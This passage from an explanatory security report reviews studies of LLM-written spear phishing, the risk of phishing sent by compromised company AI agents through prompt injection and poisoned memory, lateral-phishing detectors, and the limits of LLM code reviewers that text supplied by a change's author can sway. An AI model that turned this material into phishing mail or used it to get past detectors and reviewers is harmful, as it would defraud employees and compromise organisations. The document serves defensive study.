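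The personalised messages also covered different subjects from the generic ones, such as conferences and research collaborations, and the subject of a message can greatly affect how many people click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of simulated phishing campaigns, describes an experiment on 7,225 undergraduates with eight types of message. The average click rate was 13.3%, but a message about a threat to students' course registration reached 37.3%. Some of the remaining gap at Braunschweig may therefore come from the choice of subject.

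The result for mail personalised by a person comes from 99 messages by one expert. It is consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 34%, so the expert clearly did better than the model, but how much better is uncertain. The researchers used fairly small models that they ran on their own hardware. In a small separate trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the recipients, which suggests that stronger models would narrow the gap.

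Personalised mail written by a model got the fewest clicks from the people the model had the most information about. The researchers divided recipients into three groups by how much information the model had about them. The click rate was 12.7% in the group with the least information, 12.1% in the middle group and 6.3% in the group with the most. When Czybik and colleagues compared the messages with the source material, they found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the specific details. People with a large public presence may also be warier of unexpected invitations. They clicked slightly less on generic mail too, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

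### Safeguards for the people tested

The researchers did not ask the employees for consent, and nobody could opt out. They added the experiment to mandatory phishing training that the university already ran with the approval of its administration and staff council. The data protection officers of both institutions approved the handling of personal information.

The university told staff in advance that a phishing exercise was coming, without giving dates, and explained the study afterwards. The researchers read every message before it went out and removed four with unsuitable content. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise and how to recognise phishing. The team recorded clicks anonymously so that no employee could face consequences at work. Employees could not withdraw their results later because the team could not tell whose they were.

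### The cost of personalisation

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised messages, or roughly $0.03 each. Each message took about 45 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with seven minutes for the expert. Other studies report similar or lower costs. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, put the cost of writing one message with a commercial model at less than half a cent.

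Personalised phishing mail used to be expensive because someone had to research each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did the research and writing by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. Their automated version cost about four cents.

They also estimated whether such attacks are profitable. The expected income from one message is the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money, times the amount gained. With their 54% click rate, a 2.35% chance that a click leads to money and a gain of $136, the expected income is about $1.70 per message. With the Braunschweig click rate of 10%, it is about 32 cents, still well above the cost of writing the message.

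The estimate's weak point is the 2.35% rate, which the team borrowed from online marketing because it found no credible figure for phishing. Marketing rates range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry, and across that range an attacker would need between about 2,900 and 54,000 targets to recover the cost of building the system. The estimate supports the claim that writing costs no longer hold attackers back, but it is weak evidence of their actual profits. An attacker who hijacks a company's agent may have less to build, since the agent already has the tools.

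### Why a smaller study found click rates above 50%

Heiding and colleagues tested four kinds of phishing mail on 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing mail (the control), 54% for mail written by human experts, 54% for fully automated mail, and 56% for automated mail that a person could correct before it was sent. The journal version appeared in June 2026, but the experiment dates from 2024, when the team released its first account, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*.

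| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 7,741 university employees | 101 volunteers, recruited around universities |
| Reason for taking part | Mandatory training | A $5 gift card or donation |
| What they had been told to expect | A phishing exercise | Targeted marketing mail |
| Information available to the model | Web pages found through the email address | The volunteer's own statement of affiliation and field, plus web pages |
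| Model that wrote the mail | A small model run locally | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Personalised mail by people | A separate message for each recipient | One message for the whole group |

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference. The volunteers had agreed to receive mail tailored to their background, so an offer of research work in their own field was close to what they had signed up for. Employees at Braunschweig had been told to delete anything suspicious. The control groups support this explanation, since even ordinary phishing mail got about three times as many clicks from the volunteers as generic mail did at Braunschweig. Office staff who had neither signed up nor been warned would probably click at a rate between the two.

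The content of the mail also differed. The volunteers had stated their affiliation and field, which made them easy to identify online, and the system's profiles of them were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In about 40% of survey answers, recipients of the automated mail mentioned personal details as a reason to trust it. The stronger model probably helped as well, though neither study tested two models on comparable groups of recipients.

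The studies also seem to disagree about whether models write phishing mail as well as people do. The smaller study is weak evidence that they do. With about 25 people per group, a 54% click rate is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%. The human experts also wrote a single message to suit everyone in their group, while the model tailored each of its messages. In the Braunschweig study, the expert wrote to each person separately and did much better than the model.

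### Mail that appears to come from a colleague

In both experiments, the mail came from strangers. An earlier trial, reported in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024), is closer to the case of a compromised agent inside an organisation, because the messages appeared to come from internal accounts. The researchers sent test mail to 9,129 staff and student workers at a large public university in the United States, bypassing the university's filters. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote messages from the same instructions, and the researchers then lightly edited the professional's drafts to match the model's in subject and urgency.

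| Apparent sender | Written by | Clicked | Entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's supervisor | Model | 21.3% | 11.1% |
| Recipient's supervisor | Professional | 21.7% | 10.6% |
| University office, about an event | Model | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| University office, about an event | Professional | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar colleague | Model | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Unfamiliar colleague | Professional | 4.5% | 1.2% |

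The apparent sender affected clicks far more than whether the model or the professional wrote the message. Mail that appeared to come from a supervisor drew more than four times as many clicks as mail that appeared to come from an unfamiliar colleague, while the model's and the professional's results differed clearly only on the event message. The supervisor's message was a template with no research into the individual, yet it drew about twice as many clicks as the mail a model personalised at Braunschweig. Comparisons between universities are rough, but a known sender may increase clicks more than a well-researched message does.

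An internal address alone was not enough to draw many clicks. The click rate for mail from unfamiliar colleagues was close to the 3.9% for generic external mail at Braunschweig. However, the trial cannot fully separate the effect of the sender from that of the subject, because the supervisor wrote about professional development and the unfamiliar colleague offered a job. A job offer from a stranger might seem suspicious from any address.

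Bethany and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average score of 4.77 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the message. Urgency scored 3.43. Some respondents had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. The timing was a coincidence, but an agent with access to the mailbox could time a message in the same way.

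### How suspicious the mail looks

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues asked 70 people in the United States to rate emails for suspicion from 1 to 5. Half saw phishing mail that models had written from public Instagram posts, and the other half saw real phishing mail. Both groups also saw harmless messages. The model-written phishing scored 2.75 on average and the real phishing 4.44. The group that saw the model-written phishing rated it slightly less suspicious than the harmless messages, which scored 3.11.

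The test's choice of emails probably widened the gap. The real phishing came from a database of reported attacks, so someone had already recognised most of it. The harmless messages came from the archive of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, and office mail that old may look odd to a reader today.

The readers also weren't the people the messages were written for. They could see that a message mentioned someone's trip or hobby, but they couldn't spot wrong details that a real target would notice. The result is good evidence that awkward writing no longer gives phishing away, but much weaker evidence about whether the intended recipients would believe the messages.

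### From clicks to a breach

At the Braunschweig rates, about 8 people in an office of 200 would click on generic mail, 20 on mail personalised by a model and 48 on mail personalised by an expert. If everyone decided independently, even the generic mail would almost certainly get at least one click. Personalisation makes more difference to that chance in a small mailing. With ten recipients, it would be about 33% for generic mail, 65% for mail personalised by a model and 94% for mail personalised by an expert.

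Not every click leads to a breach, and neither of the two main experiments measured what people would have done after clicking. At Braunschweig, the link led only to a training page. In the trial by Bethany and colleagues, 11.5% of recipients clicked and 5.1% entered data, which is 44% of those who clicked. At that rate, the 20 clicks in the example would give an attacker about nine passwords. A second login step, such as a code from a phone, could make many of those passwords useless, and tight permissions limit what an attacker can do with the rest.

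Trust in the sender also seems to affect whether people enter data after clicking. About half of those who clicked on the supervisor's message did so, compared with 23% for the message from an unfamiliar colleague. A real lateral phishing attack at the same university affected seven accounts and took staff more than 2,000 hours to deal with, at an estimated cost of $73,500.

Click rates also miss some of the worst attacks, such as fraudulent requests to change bank details, as in Barracuda's demonstration.

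### What would change with a compromised company agent

A compromised agent could send phishing mail from an account that colleagues know, which would probably raise the click rate considerably. The results for the supervisor's message are the best evidence for this. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also cite an older study in which using social connections raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. The increase would be smaller for recipients who had never dealt with the account's owner.

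The agent could also draw on private correspondence, which neither main experiment supplied. The closest evidence is in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 working adults judged simulated phishing mail about their own jobs. When the model was given only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. When it was also given their name, job and responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. Participants knew the messages were fake and only stated what they would do, so the increase is more informative than either percentage.

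The same survey suggests why access to a mailbox would help an attacker. About a third of participants' comments on personal details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong, vague or out of place. One participant noticed a request for lesson plans, though the job didn't involve any. An agent that can read the correspondence would make fewer such mistakes if it can pick out the relevant details. The Braunschweig results show that a weak model can do worse with more material, but this is probably less of a problem for the much stronger models that companies now use.

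Conversation would probably also help the attacker. The experiments tested single messages, whereas an agent can reply to a colleague who has doubts. In AISI's test, the agent's replies made Sinan Can Demir doubt his own correct judgement.

Other differences would lower the success rate. Colleagues know how the account's owner normally writes and which requests usually arrive by chat or phone. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants counted the channel against the message in 58 of the 62 comments that mentioned it. A colleague can also ask the owner in person. A company that receives one report can warn everyone else and lock the account, while the experimenters let their mailings run to the end. But this depends on people reporting what they see. Among survey participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the message fell from 37% to 28%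 as the mail became more personal, and more of them said they would just delete it.

Filters could stop some messages that the experiments allowed through. They may not stop many, since the Braunschweig university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages in a separate check. Systems that look at an account's behaviour, however, have more information to use (see the section on mail records).

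Apart from the two surveys, all the experiments took place at or around universities, and it is unclear how this biases the results. Companies may have stricter payment procedures and fewer newcomers than universities. But Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and others in which model-written mail that was not tailored to individuals had click rates above 30% at some organisations, particularly smaller companies.

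In these experiments the apparent sender was always a person or an office, so it is also unclear how people would treat mail from an account they know belongs to an AI agent. Staff might be more careful with a request from software, or they might be so used to its routine messages that they stop checking them.

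## Mail records: detecting phishing sent from genuine accounts

Researchers can learn things from records of real mail that they cannot learn from experiments, such as how often attackers take over a genuine account and what they do with it. They can also use the records to test whether software recognises phishing sent from a colleague's own address, which email authentication cannot detect.

### What email authentication checks

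Email's original design lets a sender put any address in the From line. Three later standards help the receiving server check the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether a message came from a server on the list. SPF applies to the return address, where servers send notices of failed delivery. Readers rarely see this address, and it can differ from the one in the From line.

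With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the message. The receiving server checks the signature against a public key in the signing domain's records. A valid signature shows that someone with the domain's key signed the message and that the signed parts have not changed since. The signing domain can differ from the one in the From line.

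DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes that gap by passing a message only if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the From line. The domain's owner publishes a policy that asks receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) sets out the current version, which replaced the old specification in May. The update changes the lookup method for domains and drops several rarely needed settings (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026), but it does not change what a pass means.

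If an attacker controls the email account of an employee in a company's finance department and writes to a colleague, the message leaves through the company's own mail server, so SPF passes. The server signs it with the company's key, as it does all outgoing mail, so DKIM passes. The From line shows the company's domain, so DMARC passes too. These checks use no information about who wrote the message, so the result would be the same for the employee, a thief with the employee's password or a hijacked AI agent.

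Attackers can also pass authentication checks without taking over an account, by registering their own domain and setting up its records properly. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a campaign on 1 June that reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The mail passed SPF and DKIM. The senders posed as company executives but used an unrelated Slovak domain, a mismatch that a filter or careful reader could notice and that mail from a colleague's real account does not have.

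### Lateral phishing at 92 organisations

*Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019), the first large-scale study of lateral phishing, covered 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. The organisations were customers of Barracuda, an email security company where several of the researchers worked. The organisations had agreed to this use of their mail, and only authorised Barracuda staff could read it.

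The researchers collected attacks that people had reported and added others that their detector had flagged, after checking each of those by hand. They counted a pass on SPF or DKIM as evidence of lateral phishing because it helped show that a suspicious message came from a real account rather than a forged address.

Researchers studying 92 organisations found 1,902 phishing emails sent from 154 hijacked accounts at 33 of them. That is more than a third of the organisations, but the researchers had picked 23 of the 92 because of earlier reports of lateral phishing. Of the other 69, which were chosen at random, 10 (14%) had at least one attack within seven months. With a sample this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 25%.

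At least 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the takeover of a colleague's account, and 23 colleagues lost their accounts this way. Ho et al. counted a takeover only if the recipient of a phishing message later sent phishing mail too and other evidence linked the two attacks. They probably missed many victims, since an attacker may use a stolen account for something else, and they could not see accounts at other organisations. The median was one new account for every 542 colleagues targeted, and the most successful attacker gained one for every 26. Both rates are lower than most click rates in the experiments, which measure only the first step towards a takeover.

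Most of the attackers made little use of the information in the mailboxes they controlled. The 1,902 emails belonged to 180 incidents, each made up of all the emails with the same sender and subject. Only 13 incidents (7%) had content specific to the recipient or the organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. The attackers usually announced a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. In 44 incidents, the attacker wrote to at least a third of the people the account's owner had recently contacted. In most of the others, the attacker wrote to large numbers of strangers or to much of the organisation.

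Recipients replied to 107 of the hijacked accounts, often to ask whether the message was real, and 27 of the attackers using those accounts wrote back to reassure them. Thirty attackers quickly deleted traces of their mail to hide it from the accounts' owners.

### How the detector worked

Ho and colleagues built their detector on the idea that a phishing email needs a reason for the recipient to act and a harmful thing for the recipient to do, such as opening a link. They also noticed that nearly all the attackers in the early data had written to at least 25 people. The detector therefore used five signals, and the weights show how much the trained model relied on each:

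| Signal | How the detector measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Links to obscure sites | Popularity rank of the least popular domain linked in the email | 0.42 |
| Number of recipients | Every address the email went to, including hidden copies | 0.34 |
| Unusual group of recipients | Similarity to the closest group that any employee had written to in the past month | 0.17 |
| Typical phishing phrases | Whether the email contained any of about 150 words and phrases | 0.06 |
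| Links new to the organisation | Days in the past month on which an employee had sent a link to the same site | 0.01 |

To compare two groups of recipients, the detector divided the number of people who appear in both groups by the number who appear in at least one. For example, if an employee writes to Ana, Ben and Carl, and the earlier email with the most similar recipients went to Ana, Ben and Dee, the score is two divided by four, or 0.5. A score near zero means nobody at the company has recently written to a similar group.

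The researchers combined the signals using a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. They trained it on mail from 52 organisations between April and June, then tested it on mail from July to October and added 40 organisations that were not in the original training data. Each month they retrained it on the attacks found so far, as a company would in practice. It worked about as well at the new organisations as at the original 52.

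The wording of a message had little effect on the result, so better writing alone would probably not help an attacker much against this detector. The time of sending was also a poor clue. Of the 180 incidents, 147 fell within the hours when the account's owner normally sent mail, 18 fell outside those hours, and 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing for a month.

### What the results mean for one company

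In the test months the detector caught 96 of 110 known incidents, or 87.3%. It also raised 316 false alarms on 87.4 million emails, which is 3.6 per million. A company that sends one million emails a month would have roughly 10,000 mailboxes, judging by the average in the study. At the same rates, it could expect:

| | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 1.1 | 13 |
| Attacks missed | 0.2 | 2 |
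| False alarms | 3.6 | 43 |
| All alerts | 4.7 | 57 |

With about five alerts a month, the security team has time to phone every sender and ask, even though fewer than one alert in four would be real. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier method that wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless mail. At the same company, that rate would produce at least 10,000 false alarms a month, too many to check.

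Most companies of this size would probably see fewer attacks than the table suggests, since a quarter of the organisations in the test were included because of earlier attacks. The number of false alarms would stay about the same, because it depends on the amount of harmless mail. With a tenth as many attacks, the company would catch one or two a year, and only about 3% of its alerts would point to real attacks.

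False alarms were also unevenly spread. Over the four months, 44 of the 92 organisations had none, while three had 193 between them, or about 60% of the total. A company should therefore test such a detector on its own mail before relying on the average.

The 87.3% detection rate is somewhat inflated because it includes 49 incidents that only the detector found, which could not have counted as misses. Of the 61 incidents that people reported, the detector caught 47, or 77%. At least six of the 14 it missed involved attachments, which it was not designed to examine. Excluding those six, it caught about 85% of the reported incidents.

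The 49 extra incidents are also the best argument for using a detector, because they make up 45% of the known attacks in the test months and no employee had reported any of them.

### Attacks that the study could have missed

An attack entered the study only if someone reported it or a detector flagged it. Ho and colleagues warn that both methods favour mass mailings and attacks that people easily recognise. A well-informed message to one person in the finance department could escape both and be missing from the 110 incidents used to calculate the detection rate. The number of unnoticed attacks is unknown, but if there had been another 110, the detector's true rate would have been 44%.

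This bias also affects the finding that only 7% of incidents had targeted content. Targeted attacks are harder to find, so their true share in 2018 was probably higher.

The detector examined only mail with links, so it did not cover 40 reported attack emails, sent from 12 accounts, that instead contained a malicious attachment or a fake request for a money transfer. Ho and colleagues do not claim that the detector would work against an attacker who tried to evade it. They suggest adding other evidence, such as where the user logged in from and unusual searches in the mailbox.

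### Newer figures on internal phishing

Security companies' 2025 figures for the share of phishing sent from genuine accounts range from about 2% to 75%, mainly because the companies count different things. Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* uses a sample of about 797,000 attack messages from the second half of 2025. Compromised internal accounts sent 2.3% of the phishing mail in the sample. The share was 7.1% in education, where many students reuse passwords and old accounts often stay open.

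The share was higher, at 13%, for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or business partner to obtain money or information. It also rose steeply with organisation size, from 0.24% at organisations with up to 1,000 mailboxes to 23.2% at those with more than 50,000. Abnormal AI attributes this to stolen accounts being worth more at large companies, where they give access to more people and staff are less likely to know the sender personally.

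The high figures come from Cisco Talos, a security group at the network company Cisco that investigates breaches for customers. Its *IR Trends Q2 2025* found that phishing came largely from compromised accounts inside the organisation or at trusted partners, and IT-Online, a South African news site, put the share at 75%. *IR Trends Q3 2025* found that attackers used accounts they had already taken over to send further phishing in a third of all cases, up from a quarter in the previous three months. *IR Trends Q2 2026* found that internal phishing was the most common way for attackers to spread within an organisation.

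Abnormal AI's sample includes bulk phishing that has little chance of success, while Talos sees only incidents serious enough for the victim to call for help. Both sets of figures can be right if lateral phishing makes up little of the mail but causes many of the breaches. That would fit the experiments, in which people trusted a familiar sender more. But Talos's cases are not a random sample, and its percentages can jump when a single flaw leads to a wave of attacks, as happened in the third quarter of 2025.

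In one of the 2025 cases, the attacker sent almost 3,000 emails from one account to colleagues and partners. Nearly 30 employees of the targeted organisation received the message and at least three clicked. The attacker had set up mailbox rules to hide the sent messages and any replies from the account's owner. In a 2026 case, attackers sent more than 6,600 phishing and spam emails from one mailbox shortly after taking it over.

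Talos found that a lack of limits on outgoing mail had helped attackers in almost 15% of its cases that quarter. A limit can be applied without judging whether a message is honest, so it works equally well whether a thief or a hijacked agent is sending the mail. However, it would not stop a single, carefully targeted request.

Mail from a supplier's hijacked account is harder to check, because the receiving company cannot see the supplier's logins or mailbox rules. Abnormal AI found that attackers had taken over the supplier's real account in 26.5% of campaigns that asked for a change of bank details, but in under 1% of those that sent a fake invoice. Attackers seem to steal an account when a request is likely to raise suspicion. These are also the requests for which companies most need to confirm payments through another channel.

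### An AI-assisted campaign that Microsoft blocked

In September 2025 Microsoft described a phishing campaign sent the month before from a small business's hijacked email account. The messages looked like notices about a shared file, and the attachment led to a site that would probably have asked for the recipient's password. Microsoft concluded that a language model had probably written the attachment's code, which was unusually long and elaborate. The conclusion covers only the code, not the text of the email, and it is plausible but not certain because part of the evidence came from Microsoft's own AI tool, Security Copilot.

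Microsoft's filter blocked the campaign on several signs that had nothing to do with who or what wrote the code:

- The sender and the visible recipient were the same address, and the real targets were hidden.
- The attachment's name suggested one type of file, but it was another.
- The attachment led to a domain with a known link to phishing.
- Someone had deliberately made the code hard to read.
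- The site tracked its visitors in ways that are common in phishing.

Microsoft argues that AI does not change these basic features of an attack, and that machine-written code can add new clues. This is convincing for attacks that need a website or a malicious file, but much less so for a plain request from a colleague's account, which may need neither. The campaign of 1 June 2026 used no links or attachments and only asked recipients to reply. A single blocked campaign also does not show how many others got through.

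### When an AI agent sends the mail

None of these studies measured detection separately for accounts that AI agents operate, so the likely effects of agents are a matter of inference.

The attackers of 2018 rarely tailored their mail. Ho and colleagues point out that addressing hundreds of people by name would have required automation, which most attackers apparently did not think worth the effort. Language models have made such tailoring easier. Since April 2026, Talos has tracked a campaign in which attackers send automatically generated documents tailored to each victim and use the contact list of each hijacked mailbox to find more victims. The campaign shows that attackers now combine stolen accounts with automated tailoring, though Talos does not attribute the documents to AI, and simpler software could have produced them.

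Tailored mail would probably weaken a detector like the one from 2018, because the two recipient signals, which made up half of its total weight, work best when many people get the same message. Companies could respond by looking at everything an account sends over several hours instead of judging each email separately. This would still catch a large campaign but might miss a handful of careful messages.

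Agents also change what counts as normal. If an employee sends 300 emails in ten minutes, something is probably wrong, but an agent that sends payment reminders may do this every Monday. Such an agent is still more predictable than a person because its job is narrow. It writes to known customers, uses similar wording each time and links to the same payment page, so a message to the chief executive or a link to an unfamiliar site should be easier to spot than in an employee's mail. A general assistant that handles all of someone's correspondence would have no such pattern.

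Detection is harder still when an agent and an employee share an account, because a change in behaviour is hard to attribute to one or the other. In a summary of its latest *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) recommends that every agent have its own identity and a named person responsible for it. That identity would also give a detector a separate record of the agent's normal behaviour.

To detect stolen passwords, Talos advises companies to look for logins from new devices and for "impossible travel", such as a login from New York followed three minutes later by one from Tokyo. These checks can catch a thief who uses an agent's credentials from somewhere else, but they won't detect prompt injection, because the agent keeps working from its usual server with its usual access.

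If a company keeps a hijacked agent's logs, it can also use them to see which messages the agent read before it sent the phishing mail, and whether any user had asked for that mail. Comparing sent mail with user requests is not enough on its own, since it only halved the success rate of Wu and colleagues' mailbox attacks.

The cause may also be much older than the last few messages. Some agents store notes for later use, and an attacker who gets text into those notes can influence the agent's behaviour long afterwards. Microsoft's security testers have found that email is the main route for this kind of attack. An investigator would therefore need records of what the agent stored and when, as well as what it sent. Many companies do not keep even ordinary logs for long enough. Talos found logging or visibility inadequate in 42% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026, and recommends keeping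 logs for at least 90 days.

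## Theory: what automated code review can and cannot establish

An automated code reviewer can examine the whole proposed change and the software around it, while a mail filter has to judge a request from a few sentences. The reviewer still cannot settle every question about whether a change is safe, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because of where the evidence is and who wrote it.

### How review tools reach a result

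CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, converts source code into a database, runs queries that each describe a kind of flaw, and turns the matches into alerts, according to GitHub's *CodeQL documentation*. Many queries trace data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to a sensitive operation, such as a database command. If the data can get there without passing through a check, the tool raises an alert. Tracing data within one function is fast and precise, but tracing it through a whole program takes more time, so GitHub recommends limiting whole-program queries to specific sources and destinations.

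People write these queries, along with descriptions of how data moves through popular libraries. The tool may lose track of data in a library that nobody has described, and GitHub warns that code in an unsupported language may produce no alerts. A scan with no alerts can therefore mean that the code is fine or that the tool had no way to find the problem.

Dependency scanners compare the outside packages a project uses with lists of packages reported as vulnerable or malicious. Secret scanners search for text that looks like a password or access key, often by its fixed format. Both checks are fast but narrow. Lists of reported packages could not have protected the first systems that installed Mythos 5's package from PyPI, because nobody had reported it yet. Secret scanners can find keys left in the code but don't detect code that will collect keys later.

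An LLM reviewer usually receives the diff, the pull request's description and some surrounding code. It can detect problems that no query describes, but its results are less consistent. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran their own reviewer, PRGuard, twice on the same 44 vulnerable pull requests. PRGuard's decision on whether to block the change differed between runs for 18% of the pull requests with one language model and 25% with another.

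LLM reviewers also reject correct code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often, or defend a wrong decision with a persuasive explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached it.

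A classifier scores how likely each change is to be malicious, and the company decides which scores need attention. Developers can train a classifier on labelled examples, as Ho and colleagues did for email, or prompt a language model to make the same judgement. A trained classifier works best on attacks that resemble its examples, which is a problem when few malicious changes are publicly known. A prompted language model needs no examples but has the same weaknesses as other LLM reviewers.

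### Why no tool can be right about every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a much broader result. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given property, if that property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, and some programs have it while others lack it.

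No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether it sends access keys to an outsider. Someone could take any harmless calculation and write a program that runs it and then sends the keys. This program sends the keys only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect tool could also be used to tell whether the calculation finishes. Turing proved that no tool can do this for every calculation. Schwartzbach's *Lecture Notes on Static Analysis* uses the same kind of argument for a much simpler question, whether a variable always keeps the same value. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several problems in malware analysis that no program can solve in general, including detecting viruses and detecting behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

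The theorem rules out a tool that always gives an answer and is always right, but a tool that errs in only one direction can still be useful. For example, a tool could approve a change only if it can prove that the change never sends data outside the company, and flag everything else. It would flag some harmless code but never approve code that sends data out. A tool that flagged everything would also never approve such code, so the practical challenge is to approve as much harmless code as possible.

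Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis* points out that tests can reveal errors but cannot show that there are none, while an analysis that uses suitable approximations can cover every possible execution of a program and provide guarantees. When Sinan Can Demir ran the myNetwork code in isolation, he got good evidence that it was malicious. If nothing had happened, the run would have been much weaker evidence that the code was safe.

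The theorem is about all possible programs, but a project can also refuse code that is too convoluted for reviewers to check. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly recommends redefining the problem of virus detection to find solutions that work well in practice. However, any guarantee covers only the property that someone chose to check, and LLM reviewers offer no guarantee because they can both miss malicious code and flag harmless code.

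### Code does not reveal intent

Even a perfect analysis of a program's behaviour would not always show whether a change is malicious. Code that copies customer records to an outside server might be stealing them or making a backup that the company ordered. Similarly, the program that the unauthorised version of Cline installed was legitimate, but users had not asked for it.

A reviewer can ask whether a change does what the project wants and whether it leaves the software open to attack. Answering the first question requires a reliable statement of what the project wants. If a hijacked agent adds a backdoor while fixing a bug, comparing the change with the bug report may reveal the extra code. This comparison is much less useful if the attacker wrote the report.

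Chen and colleagues call a pull request malicious if it introduces a vulnerability or leaves one exploitable through an incomplete fix, regardless of who wrote it or why. Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, contains 89 such pull requests. They took 33 from project histories in which an earlier security fix had been incomplete, and made 44 by leaving out or reversing part of a published fix. The other 12 contain new vulnerabilities that PRGuard helped them find in real software.

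This definition makes sense for deciding whether to merge a change, since an attacker can exploit an honest mistake just as easily as a deliberate one. Intent matters more afterwards, because correcting the flaw may be enough if it was a mistake, but if an attacker planted it, the company also has to lock the submitting account and re-examine all its other submissions.

### A vulnerability that the diff does not show

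One of the 12 new vulnerabilities was in an automation platform where users run AI agents. When an agent pauses for a person to approve its next step, the platform saves the conversation and the proposed action as a checkpoint. A pull request added a way to resume a paused run. The user sends the run's identifier, and the platform loads the matching checkpoint.

Nothing checks that the run belongs to the user's project. Someone with a valid identifier from another project could read the saved conversation and make the approval decision. Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a working copy of the platform, and the vendor later confirmed the flaw. To notice it, a reviewer has to combine four facts:

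1. The new code takes the run identifier from the body of the user's request.
2. The permission check covers the project named in the web address, but not the identifier in the body.
3. The code that loads checkpoints, which the pull request did not change, searches by run identifier alone.
4. Comparable code does tie its lookup to an owner, which suggests that this lookup should too.

The new code would be safe if the older code checked who owned the run. The diff alone doesn't show whether it does, so the reviewer has to follow the identifier into a file that the pull request didn't change.

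CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial LLM reviewer, was right to block this pull request, but its reason, the way the user's browser displayed a secret, was unrelated to the actual flaw. If the developer had fixed only the reported problem, users could still have opened other projects' checkpoints.

Chen and colleagues sort cases by how far a reviewer must look for the deciding evidence. That evidence may be in the diff, elsewhere in the files the pull request changes, in files connected to them by a function call or an import, or in unconnected files that do a similar job. A reviewer can find the checkpoint flaw by following a connection between files, and software can follow such connections automatically.

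Files that only do a similar job may have no useful connection for a reviewer to follow. In a pull request for a workflow platform, the deciding evidence was in eight functions in other files that lacked a permission check. A search for code that used the same shared permission routine returned 92 places, too many to single out those eight. So access to the whole repository is not enough if the reviewer doesn't know what to compare. In a small trial of three such cases, a coding agent that could search freely found none of the vulnerabilities.

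### Why missing checks are hard to find

A reviewer can quote a dangerous command, but can't quote a check that was never written. To establish that a check is missing, Chen and colleagues require evidence that the program can reach a sensitive operation without one and that the project needs a check at that point. The second part is often harder to show, because many functions, such as one that displays a public page, don't need a permission check. If a pull request deletes an existing check, however, the diff shows the deleted line.

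Evidence that code is missing a check can come from a similar function that has one or from a rule in the project's documentation. Chen and colleagues note that static analysis tools compared related code in this way before LLM reviewers existed. One such tool, RoleCast, groups a web application's code by role to infer which security checks are missing.

This approach needs similar code that is correct for comparison. It cannot catch a missing check in the first function of its kind, or when every similar function also lacks the check. A written rule that every checkpoint lookup must specify a project would avoid both problems. Developers could also make the project a required input to the lookup function, so that ordinary software tools would report an error if someone left it out.

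### Reviewing text that the author supplied

Text written by a code change's author can sway the LLM reviewing the change. As a defence, Chen and colleagues propose treating everything the author supplies as a claim to verify, including the description, comments, documentation and tests. If the author writes in a comment that another function has already checked the user's permission, the reviewer should find that function and confirm that it does. A passing test is not enough, because the author may have built the same false assumption into it.

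The reviewer checks these claims against the repository as it was before the pull request. The defence assumes that this version is trustworthy, but it may already contain a malicious change, as could happen after someone like Jia Tan becomes a maintainer. Wu and colleagues' email defence similarly checks claims about a mailbox against its real state.

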